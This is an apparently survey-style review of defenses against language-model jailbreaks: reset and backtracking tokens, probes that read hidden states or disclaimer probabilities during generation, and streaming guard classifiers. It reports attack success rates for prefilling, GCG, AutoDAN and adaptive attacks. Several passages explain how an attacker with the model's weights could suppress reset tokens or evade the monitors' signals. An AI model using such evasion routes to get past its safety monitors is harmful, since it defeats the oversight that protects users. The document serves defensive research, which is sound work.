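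Fine-tuning alone did little because the models almost never used the token. After DPO, they used it in at least half of their answers on the safety tests, far more often than the ordinary models gave unsafe answers. Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, and in one published example the model declines a request, resets, and declines it again. The imprecise second kind of preference pair may partly explain the unnecessary resets. Ordinary answers suffered little because the models hardly ever reset outside the safety tests.

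Zhang and colleagues started from base models because the official chat versions have already had extensive safety training, so the comparison doesn't show what a reset token would add to those versions. Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe starts for training and graded the results. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, the model may never learn to reset there, and the test would miss the failure.

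Resets helped more when the models sampled at random. At a temperature of 1, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama model, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for the model with resets. A single answer from the reset model was safer than the better of two answers from the ordinary one.

A user who keeps asking still gets an unsafe answer fairly often. Over ten samples per prompt, the Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. For Gemma, the shares were 39% with resets and more than 80% without. The relative advantage shrinks with repeated attempts. The ordinary Llama model was about five times as likely as the one with resets to give an unsafe answer on one attempt, and about four times as likely over ten. Zhang and colleagues call the safety levels under sampling "far from user expectations".

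### Results against jailbreaks

In the jailbreak tests, the attacker has the model's weights and knows about the reset token, but attacks a hosted copy of the model. They cannot put the token into the prompt or change its probability directly. The table gives the attack success rates and, in parentheses, the share of answers that contained a reset. The GCG and AutoDAN tests used 200 prompts.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with resets | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with resets |
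|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) |

Prefilling closely resembles the training examples, which also place an unsafe start after a plain request, so even the models with fine-tuning alone resisted it fairly well. It succeeded 25.2% of the time against Llama with fine-tuning alone, compared with 85.6% against its ordinary counterpart. The same fine-tuned model had almost no defense against GCG and AutoDAN, which use prompts that look nothing like the training data and succeeded 60.5% and 81.0% of the time, respectively.

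Resemblance to the training data may also explain why GCG beat prefilling, even though prefilling gets its affirmative opening without a search. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model judges its own text less reliably after GCG's gibberish suffix because the suffix is unlike the data it was trained on.

### The adaptive attack and why AutoDAN beat it

An attacker who knows about the reset token must make the model write harmful text without producing a reset at any position, since one late reset would delete everything before it. Zhang and colleagues built an attack based on GCG that searches for a suffix meeting both conditions. They gave it up to one hour per prompt on an H100, a data-center graphics processor, which is about four times the usual computation for GCG.

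The attack succeeded against Llama 21.0% of the time. It kept the model from resetting in 63.5% of cases, so at least 42.5% of cases produced neither a reset nor harmful text. Achieving either goal alone was apparently much easier for the search than achieving both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the model getting a new chance to reset at every token.

AutoDAN, which does not account for the reset token, succeeded 37.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that it produces long prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks, unlike anything the model saw in training. A second reason is that Llama sometimes discarded its harmful start and then wrote harmful text again, with the AutoDAN prompt still in its context. Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers to AutoDAN, so at most 15.5% of the attacks could have succeeded without a reset, and at least 21.5% succeeded after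 one.

The adaptive attack did not test this weakness. It was designed only to prevent resets, on the assumption that whatever follows a reset is safe. The justification is that an operator could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, but the models in the experiment wrote their own second answers. A fixed refusal would have limited AutoDAN's success rate to 15.5% on Llama. It would have helped Gemma much less, because Gemma reset in only 23.5% of its answers to AutoDAN.

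The 21.0% is therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone who knows the defense can still use any existing attack, so the worst-case success rate is at least 37% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. On Gemma, the tailored attack did worse than ordinary GCG despite using more information and computation, which suggests that its search was weak. A stronger test would have combined AutoDAN's readable prompts with knowledge of the reset token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested remain far from adequately robust.

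### The cost of a reset

Every discarded token takes time to generate. On the harmful test requests, where about half of Llama's answers contained a reset, the first useful token arrived about one second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. Speed hardly changed on ordinary conversations.

An operator can adjust how readily the model resets by adding a bias to the reset token's logit. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset at any position by about 148. This bias removed most of the slowdown and left safety at a similar level, so the model must often have been very confident when it reset. A bias of −20 roughly doubled the unsafe rate, to about 3%, which is still below the ordinary model's 5.2%.

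Resets also cause a problem that these timings do not measure, in applications that display an answer as the model writes it. A reset can come at any point, so the application cannot know that text is final until the answer ends. It must either hold back the whole answer or sometimes withdraw text that the user has begun to read.

### Repairing only the faulty part

A full reset suits requests that the model should have refused from the start, but it's wasteful when a long and useful answer contains one offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage, using a method called *BSAFE* ("backtracking for safety").

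After writing such a passage, the model produces a backtrack token and repeats the passage word for word. It then produces a replace token, writes a safe substitute and continues the answer. Each type of violation can have its own tokens, so an operator can adjust or switch off one rule without affecting the others. For example, a medical researcher might turn off a rule against giving medical information.

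For training, Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions with answers that start well and then turn harmful, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. The loss covers only the text after the harmful passage. The model learns to copy harmful text only when that text is already in the answer.

BSAFE was tested only against prefilling. A custom test used 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic, with Gemini 2.0 as the judge. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time on the ordinary chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 9% with BSAFE. On HEx-PHI, prefilling succeeded 61.0% of the time without BSAFE and 5.7% with it.

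A model labeled "reset" scored 45% on the 100 answers, which Sel and colleagues take as evidence that resets work poorly when harm appears in the middle of an answer. But in describing the experiment, they attribute this baseline to the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which has no reset token. The 45% therefore probably doesn't measure the method of Zhang and colleagues.

BSAFE barely changed scores on two mathematics benchmarks, but its training data included the training problems from both. A later study, partly by the same researchers, found much worse results on general chat questions, where Gemini 2.0 rated a BSAFE model's answers above an ordinary chat model's only 28.2% of the time. The generated training answers had been generic and of lower quality.

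Sel and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights and the method, but they do not run an attack that uses this knowledge to search for effective prefills or prompts. They acknowledge that the method needs testing against other kinds of attack.

### Learning from its own mistakes

The later study, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), presents RLBF, a method that replaces the repeated passage with a single command. The model names the type of violation and then produces a token meaning "delete the last X tokens". The application deletes them, but the model continues from its full context, including the deleted passage.

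The table uses an example in which an answer should have 500 tokens, tokens 301 to 320 are harmful, and a safe substitute also takes 20 tokens.

| Method | What the model writes after token 320 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Reset token and a new 500-token answer | 821 |
| BSAFE | Two special tokens, the 20 harmful tokens again, 20 new ones and the remaining 180 | 542 |
| RLBF | Two special tokens, 20 new ones and the remaining 180 | 522 |

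RLBF used 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, saving about three seconds on a hosted model. The command depends on an accurate count, because if X is too small, part of the harmful passage stays in the answer.

Sel and colleagues also changed the training data. They took good answers from the model they were training and inserted a harmful passage into each, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue. Training on this data, called BSAFE+, eliminated the loss of quality, with the model's answers winning 49.4% of comparisons against the ordinary chat model's.

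Fine-tuning shows the model somebody else's mistakes. In a second stage, the model writes its own answers, and a critic, which is another language model, looks for harmful passages and checks the deletions. Reinforcement learning then favors answers with a high reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Left harmful text in the answer | −1 |
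| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |

Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, these rewards penalize an unnecessary deletion directly. Let $p$ be the probability that a passage is harmful. If the model always continues well after a deletion, deleting earns more on average when

$$p - 0.5\,(1-p) > -p + (1-p)$$

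which means when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. The rewards thus favor deleting a passage that is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

A successful deletion gets the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout, so the rewards give the model little incentive to avoid harmful text in the first place, apart from the risk that the correction goes wrong.

### Results of reinforcement learning

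Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with one to nine billion weights. Some tests used harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. "Middle filling" inserts harmful text after a harmless beginning. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges where the paper reports results for all five models.

| Test | Ordinary chat model | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|
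| LMSYS, undisguised | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| LMSYS, middle filling | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

Fine-tuning was enough against middle filling, which resembles the training examples. Reinforcement learning helped most on undisguised requests, where the model has to detect harmful content in its own output.

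The last four rows may not be a fair comparison. All four figures for the ordinary chat model are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not among the five models. Sel and colleagues do not state which model they used for these tests. If they took the baseline from the earlier paper, the columns compare different models, and part of the difference may not come from the defense.

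Another test used the undisguised LMSYS requests to find where the protection comes from. Its figures match those of the smallest Llama model, which gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests before training and 1% afterwards. Blocking the tokens that trigger a deletion raised the rate to 18%, while blocking them only in the middle of the answer raised it to 7%.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to write harmful text in the first place. The test supports this only weakly, since the drop from 24% to 18% is much smaller than the drop from 18% to 1%. Most of the protection comes from deleting harmful text, as the rewards would suggest. The operator therefore has to hold back enough text that deletions happen before the user sees it. Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer, but a deletion longer than the buffer would still remove text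 already on the screen.

RLBF still worked well with a less accurate critic. The main critic classified about 98% of 100 handmade examples correctly. With a weaker critic that classified 82% correctly, attacks on undisguised LMSYS requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, up from 1% to 2%.

Scores on four general benchmarks, none of which measures over-refusal, stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original models' scores. Training used about 800 GPU hours and 300,000 examples per model, while the reset token used fewer than 14,000 pairs.

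Sel and colleagues also used Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack to try to suppress the deletion tokens. RLBF's attack success rates stayed at 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, and those for BSAFE+ moved by at most 0.4 percentage points. The defense may be hard to suppress, but the search may also have failed, since blocking the deletion tokens directly had a large effect on undisguised requests. Sel and colleagues do not report how often the attack prevented a deletion, which would help distinguish these explanations. Their main comparisons also omit AutoDAN, which had been stronger than this attack against the reset token.

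Reasoning models can learn to correct flawed reasoning without deleting it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) presents RECAP, a method that starts some training answers with up to 500 tokens of flawed reasoning and rewards the model for recovering. In one prefilling test, 69% of the first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model wasn't just reacting to the end of the inserted text. However, the unsafe reasoning stays in the output, so an operator who displays the model's reasoning would also display the unsafe part.

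### When a customer retrains the model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which can weaken a trained behavior such as resetting. Zhang and colleagues excluded this case from their tests. *MetaDefense* (2025), which presents a competing defense, tests it by training Qwen2.5-3B to reset and then fine-tuning it on a news classification task, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data.

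Undisguised harmful requests then succeeded 13.7% of the time, and requests in three jailbreak templates succeeded 42.9% to 63.5% of the time. The template with the lowest rate succeeded 41.4% of the time against a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning, in what appears to be the same setup, so the reset token gave no measurable protection beyond that fine-tuning there.

Sel and colleagues propose a way to protect BSAFE during such fine-tuning. At each token of the customer's data, the system checks how likely the original BSAFE model was to start a correction. If the probability is above 1%, training preserves the original probabilities of the special tokens at that position. Elsewhere, the model learns from the customer's data as usual. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI succeeded 7.7% of the time. The rate was 80.3% with the method Qi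 and colleagues had proposed, which protects only the first few tokens.

*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, in which the model is trained to insert a warning token into harmful text while changing the rest of the answer as little as possible. The operator monitors the token's probability and withholds the answer once that probability passes a threshold, which was only 0.1% for two of the three models tested. The model doesn't write a second answer, so a jailbreak cannot corrupt one, as AutoDAN did with Llama. Xhonneux and colleagues also stored this training in a separate set of LoRA weights, which an operator can add again after a customer has fine-tuned the model. They report that this restored much of the lost safety.

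## Safety signals read during generation

A model has to learn to produce the red flag token of Xhonneux and colleagues as a warning. Other defenses make the stronger assumption that even a jailbroken model carries detectable signs that its output is harmful, and that these signs become clearer as it generates more text. If this is right, an operator can detect them during generation and intervene before the answer is complete.

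*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* calls this "latent safety-awareness". It starts from the observation that models sometimes end a harmful answer with a disclaimer. The researchers infer that the model registered the harm all along, but the pull toward fluent continuation overrode it. A simpler explanation is that warnings often follow such text in the training data, so the model adds one by imitation. A detector works equally well under either explanation, as long as the signal separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

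### SafeProbing: testing the answer with a phrase

SafeProbing, published in January 2026, turns the disclaimer into a measurement. At each check it takes the answer so far, appends "Note that this is", and computes how likely the model would be to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees these words. The score is the average loss over the tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of the last three words:

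$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid x,\, y_{\le t},\, s,\, d_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far and $s$ the appended opening. A low loss means the model assigns a high probability to the disclaimer as a continuation. If the loss falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than 13.5% per token, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

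It runs this check at a random 20% of the tokens. One published example, a guide to identity theft, shows why a single check at the end would not be enough. The loss was 4.37 after the general introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 during the concrete steps, and rose to 5.29 after a closing remark about prevention. The signal depends on what the model has just written, so it can become clearer as the model writes and then fade again.

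The table shows how much the timing matters for the success rates of three attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and DRA. ReNeLLM nests a rewritten request inside another task, and DRA disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it.

| Model and attack | No defense | Check at the end only | 5% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 73.3% | 71.2% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
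| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 79.6% | 66.9% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DRA | 94.4% | 38.5% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 84.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ReNeLLM | 99.2% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B, DRA | 84.4% | 9.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The original model writes the answer, but a fine-tuned copy computes the loss. The copy was trained on about 900 labeled examples to find the disclaimer more likely after harmful text and less likely after harmless text. A test with the original Qwen model computing the loss shows how much of the signal existed before this training. In that test, the three attacks in the table failed 90.3% of the time on average, and SafeProbing wrongly refused 23 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. With the trained copy, the attacks failed 93.1% of the time, with 18 wrong refusals. The untrained model could match that 93.1% only with a looser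 threshold of 2.5, which led to 38 wrong refusals. Most of the signal was evidently in the model already, and training made it better at separating harmful from harmless text.

The main experiment used seven attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. SafeProbing cut the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral. SafeDecoding, with newly trained experts and default settings, left it at 67.3% and 80.7%.

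Undisguised requests from HEx-PHI got through more often than most of the jailbreaks, 9.0% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 11.0% on Mistral. The phrase may be part of the reason, since not everything harmful is illegal. DRA was harder to stop on other models. In a smaller test with MaliciousInstruct requests, it succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B.

The score depends heavily on the phrase's wording. After AutoDAN answers from Qwen2.5, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". The researchers take the lower loss as a sign of better detection, but they compared the phrases only on harmful answers, and a phrase that is likely after any text would also score low. The result does show that the probe measures how naturally certain words follow a passage, so each phrase would need its own threshold.

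The quality of ordinary answers barely drops, because the original model still writes every token. GSM8K scores did not change, and average ratings on Just-Eval fell from 4.64 to 4.63 for Qwen2.5 and from 4.38 to 4.33 for Mistral. Generation took 48% longer when 20% of the tokens were checked and 12% longer when 5% were checked.

### TrajGuard: following the hidden states

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The paper compares these states for harmless instructions, openly harmful instructions and jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the states for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless instructions. As the model answered a jailbreak, its states moved toward those for openly harmful instructions, almost at once in Vicuna and after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2.

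This is the most direct evidence that the signs become clearer during generation. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker can hide a prompt's purpose behind harmless language, but an answer that gives usable steps has to spell them out. However, the drift does not establish that the model represents the text as wrong. Instructions about harmful topics define the harmful region, so an answer could move toward it just by turning to such a topic.

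Before deployment, Liu and colleagues fit the two regions on 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. They call the method training-free because the model's weights stay the same, but it does need these labeled examples. At each token, TrajGuard then takes these steps:

1. At eight selected layers, it measures the distance from the current hidden state to the center of the harmless region, $d_B$, and to the center of the harmful region, $d_M$. Both distances take into account how widely the examples in each region spread.
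2. It computes the risk $d_B - d_M$ for each layer, averages it over the last eight tokens after dropping extreme values, and then averages over the layers. This gives $\bar r_t$.
3. It updates a running score, $p_t = 0.2\,\bar r_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}$.
4. If the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses generation and asks a judge whether the answer so far is safe. By default the judge is the same model with a special prompt.
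5. If the judge finds the text unsafe, the answer ends there. Otherwise TrajGuard resets the score to zero and generation continues.

The running score reacts slowly by design. If $\bar r_t$ jumped from zero to a constant value, the score would be 59% of the way to that value after four tokens and 91% after eleven. One alarming word therefore has little effect, but the model can write a sentence or so before the score triggers an alarm.

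The table gives the average success rates of 12 attacks on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest rating. The two guard models filtered only the prompts.

| Model | No defense | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
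| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's 95% defense rate is the average share of attacks that failed. About 35% failed without any defense, so TrajGuard stopped roughly 92% of those that would have worked. It beat Qwen3Guard by only about three percentage points, and did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard on Mistral.

For most attacks, TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens on average, but for DeepInception it took about 86 tokens, two thirds of the 128-token limit. TrajGuard was least effective against DeepInception, which succeeded 6% to 19% of the time, and against requests written in cipher, which succeeded 10% to 19% of the time.

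Liu and colleagues also replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of the same two attacks, and the attack success rates fell to at most 6% for DeepInception and 10% for cipher. Since only the judge had changed, TrajGuard must have raised an alarm in many of the earlier failures, but the model then judged its own answer safe. The hidden states can thus contain a usable sign of harm even when the model, if asked, wrongly calls its answer safe.

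The judge also keeps false positives low. The reported false positive rate of 1.5% is an increase over the undefended Vicuna, which already refused 37.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. Without the judge, false positives rose by 18.4 percentage points. TrajGuard called the judge for about one in 17 ordinary instructions, but for almost half of the XSTest prompts. The whole system added an average of 5.2 milliseconds per token.

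Persistence also involves a trade-off. When a single risky token triggered the judge, 2% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, but false positives rose by 8.9 points. Waiting for five risky tokens limited that rise to 0.8 points, but 10% of attacks succeeded.

### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

SafeProbing and TrajGuard can only stop an answer. *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates the candidates for each next token, so the system can favor the safer ones. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as rewriting unsafe continuations step by step instead of rejecting the request outright.

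A system that judges tokens one at a time can refuse harmless requests. Tan and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a process in Linux, where the word "kill" looks dangerous by itself. Their method, SEAT, adds up risk over the whole answer and works on four versions of the answer at once, called branches.

In each branch, a separate reward model with one billion weights gives every likely next token $v$ a safety score $s_t(v)$ between 0 and 1. SEAT combines these scores with the main model's probabilities $p_t(v)$ to get the risk of the current step, and smooths it over time:

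$$U_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\big(1 - s_t(v)\big), \qquad R_t = 0.8\,R_{t-1} + 0.2\,U_t$$

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.7 and a safety score of 0.2, it adds 0.56 to the risk of that step, but only 0.11 to the smoothed risk. SEAT converts $R_t$ into a safety value, weighted 80% on the branch's own risk and 20% on how it compares with the other branches. It refuses only if all four branches are below 0.75 at the same time. Otherwise, it returns the safest branch.

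The paper describes growing each branch by random sampling, but its algorithm always picks the candidate with the highest safety score. As written, the algorithm would produce four identical branches from the same prompt, so some sampling must take place.

SEAT's average risk score per step was 0.72 on 200 harmful prompts and 0.43 on 200 harmless but suspicious-sounding ones. When single steps were compared, the harmless prompt had the higher score 37% of the time, and smoothing reduced this to 10%. These results support accumulating risk over an answer. They are weaker evidence of latent awareness in a jailbroken model, because the safety scores come from the outside reward model.

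On Vicuna, four attacks succeeded 0% to 6% of the time, and SEAT wrongly refused 3% of the prompts in XSTest and 9% of those in OR-Bench, a similar collection. On Llama 2, the attacks succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, and the wrong refusal rates were 10% and 26%, respectively. The judge, Llama Guard 3 1B, is closely related to the reward model and might make the same mistakes. But a second judge, from the Qwen family, also rated the answers as mostly safe, with averages of at most 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

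Removing the comparison between branches raised wrong refusals on XSTest from 3% to 41%, and removing the smoothing as well raised them to 93%. Harmless requests took 31.4 seconds on average, 38% longer than with greedy decoding.

Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on attack success that is lower with smoothing than when single tokens are judged, provided that harmful and harmless requests differ in average risk at every step. The bound has little practical value. With their smoothing setting, the measured average risk of 0.43 for harmless requests and a 5% false-alarm target, the formula gives a refusal threshold of about 1.25 even for a single check. Risk cannot exceed 1, so a system with this threshold would never refuse.

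TERM intervenes inside the model. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure attention entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. For attention weights $p_i$ on $K$ tokens,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

The value is 0 if all attention goes to one token and 1 if it is even. TERM computes a baseline at the end of the prompt and then tracks how far the entropy rises above it, less a small margin. It divides this deviation by its own recent size and converts the result into an activation $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. A small deviation that persists therefore ends up counting about as much as a large one. TERM accumulates the activations and uses the total to scale what one layer adds to the hidden states of recent tokens:

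$$C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta\,C_t)$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how long past activations continue to count, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the intervention. At $\omega_t = 1$ the layer works normally, at 0 it adds nothing, and below 0 its contribution reverses. TERM doesn't push the model toward a predefined refusal.

The table gives averages over seven attacks and over two sets of harmless requests.

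| Model | Attack success, before → after | Wrong refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 1.6% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% → 10.7% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% → 13.0% | 12.6% → 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 31.6% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% → 20.9% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.3% → 36.7% | 8.7% → 11.7% |

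The first three are the main test models, and the gains on the others are uneven. TERM barely helped Qwen3-8B, although it worked well on a smaller model of the same family.

TERM offers weak support for the claim of latent awareness. Dang and colleagues call the accumulated signal "not a label of harmfulness", because harmless answers can also produce lasting deviations. At the best layers, attention entropy separated harmful requests from GSM8K problems almost perfectly, but school math problems differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harm.

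In the ablations on Llama 3.1, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time when TERM could weaken the layer's contribution but not reverse it, almost as often as without a defense. TERM refused 77.8% of harmless requests without the prompt baseline and 83.4% without accumulation. The reversal stops the attacks, and the entropy signal seems mainly to keep it from affecting harmless answers. Dang and colleagues show that the intervention moves the hidden states toward refusal for GCG prompts and away from it for XSTest prompts, but they don't explain why reversing one layer should have opposite effects on the two kinds of request. The model kept 94.3% of its normal speed.

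### Timing, false alarms and informed attackers

The methods differ in how early they can act and in what a mistake costs the user.

| Method | What it reads | Text needed first | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeProbing | Probability of a disclaimer | Enough for harm to appear before a check | A refusal replaces the answer |
| TrajGuard | Hidden states, then the text | Usually 18–33 tokens, sometimes over 80 | A pause, and a refusal only if the judge agrees |
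| Root Defense Strategies | Candidate tokens | None | A different choice of words |
| SEAT | Token probabilities and outside safety scores | None, but risk builds up over several tokens | Another branch can replace the risky one, and SEAT refuses if all four fail |
| TERM | Attention entropy | None, but the signal builds up over several tokens | A changed internal state, which may alter the answer |

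As with the reset token, an operator who displays each token as it is generated would show the user text that the defense later rejects. For most attacks that TrajGuard stops, the user would see the first 18 to 33 tokens of the response. Separate guard models that read the response as it streams have the same problem.

Correcting an answer is less disruptive than refusing to give one, but users may not notice when SEAT or TERM wrongly changes an answer, because the result can look normal. After a wrongful refusal, they can rephrase the question. In a comparison of answers to ordinary instructions, models defended by TERM kept their general quality, winning between 48.8% and 51.9% of the time against their undefended versions.

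The main experiments with SafeProbing, TrajGuard, SEAT and TERM did not test attackers who knew the signal and tried to suppress it. The attacks on SEAT, for instance, used the same settings as the SafeDecoding experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could optimize the path of the hidden states to avoid detection. Tan and colleagues expect attackers to exploit fixed thresholds and propose studying random ones. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

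The omission matters because SafeProbing, TrajGuard and TERM compute their signals from the model's weights. An attacker who has those weights can compute the same signals and use them in the search for a prompt, much as the adaptive attack on the reset token did. Checking at random positions would protect SafeProbing only against prompts that keep the loss high for part of the answer. TrajGuard stops an answer only if both its monitor and its judge flag it, so an attacker needs to evade only one of them.

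## Guard models that stop a response while it streams

A streaming guard is a separate classifier that reads a response as the main model generates it and can stop the generation early. Unlike TrajGuard or TERM, it needs only the text, so an operator can use it with a model whose weights they don't have.

Most guard models, such as Llama Guard, classify finished responses. As with the reset token, the operator must then either hold back the whole response or sometimes withdraw text that the user has begun to read. If the operator holds it back, a 500-token answer generated at 40 tokens per second would appear all at once after 12.5 seconds instead of streaming.

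Running the same classifier on every partial response doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier was trained only on complete responses. An opening such as "To make this compound, you first need" can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable recipe.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to classify whole responses, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When it judged the same responses token by token, it wrongly flagged 36.8%, even though a response counted as harmful only after ten alarms.

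### The Streaming Content Monitor

To close this gap, Li and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) on labels for individual tokens. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, of which 12,837 have a harmful response. The responses come from an existing safety dataset and from an uncensored model. Li and colleagues labeled them in three steps:

1. A language model split each response into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless.
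2. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none.
3. In each harmful sentence, a program marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless.

These labels are crude. In a sentence about breaking into someone's email, "email" counts as a harmful word. The test set comes from the same filtered data, and the second step also made the test easier by removing the 45% of harmless responses in which the language model had flagged something as harmful. These are the borderline cases that a guard is most likely to stop by mistake.

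SCM has two classifiers on top of a shared language model. The token scorer judges each token from the prompt and the text so far, and the holistic scorer judges the whole response at its last token. Training minimizes

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two terms penalize wrong token labels and wrong response labels. The third connects them:

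$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\big)$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the harm score for the whole response and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token. If the response scores 0.9 and its highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. This encourages the token scorer to give at least one token a high score in every harmful response. The term does not enforce Li and colleagues' other goal, that harmless responses contain no harmful tokens, because raising $c_{\text{tok}}$ always lowers the loss. Removing the term from the largest SCM raised the share of missed harmful responses from 2.8% to 7.6% and lowered false alarms from 2.3% to 0.7%.

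After training, the operator discards the holistic scorer. The token scorer runs in parallel with the main model and stops the response once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold. The main tests used $k = 4$, and the four tokens did not have to be adjacent.

The table compares SCM with classifiers of the same size trained on whole responses. The F1 score for harmful responses combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged). Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for harmless responses.

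| Guard | What it reads | Macro F1 | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ordinary training | Whole responses | 98.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1.5B, ordinary training | Fragments | 87.8% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| 1.5B, SCM | Fragments | 97.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 7B, ordinary training | Whole responses | 92.8% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 7B, ordinary training | Fragments | 78.6% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
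| 7B, SCM | Fragments | 97.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

SCM almost matches whole-response detection at the smaller size and beats it at the larger one. However, the larger whole-response classifier did worse than the smaller one, so it was probably a weak baseline.

SCM stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30%. It has to check harmless responses to the end. Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, so stopping at 18% would let the user see about 75 words unless the operator holds some text back.

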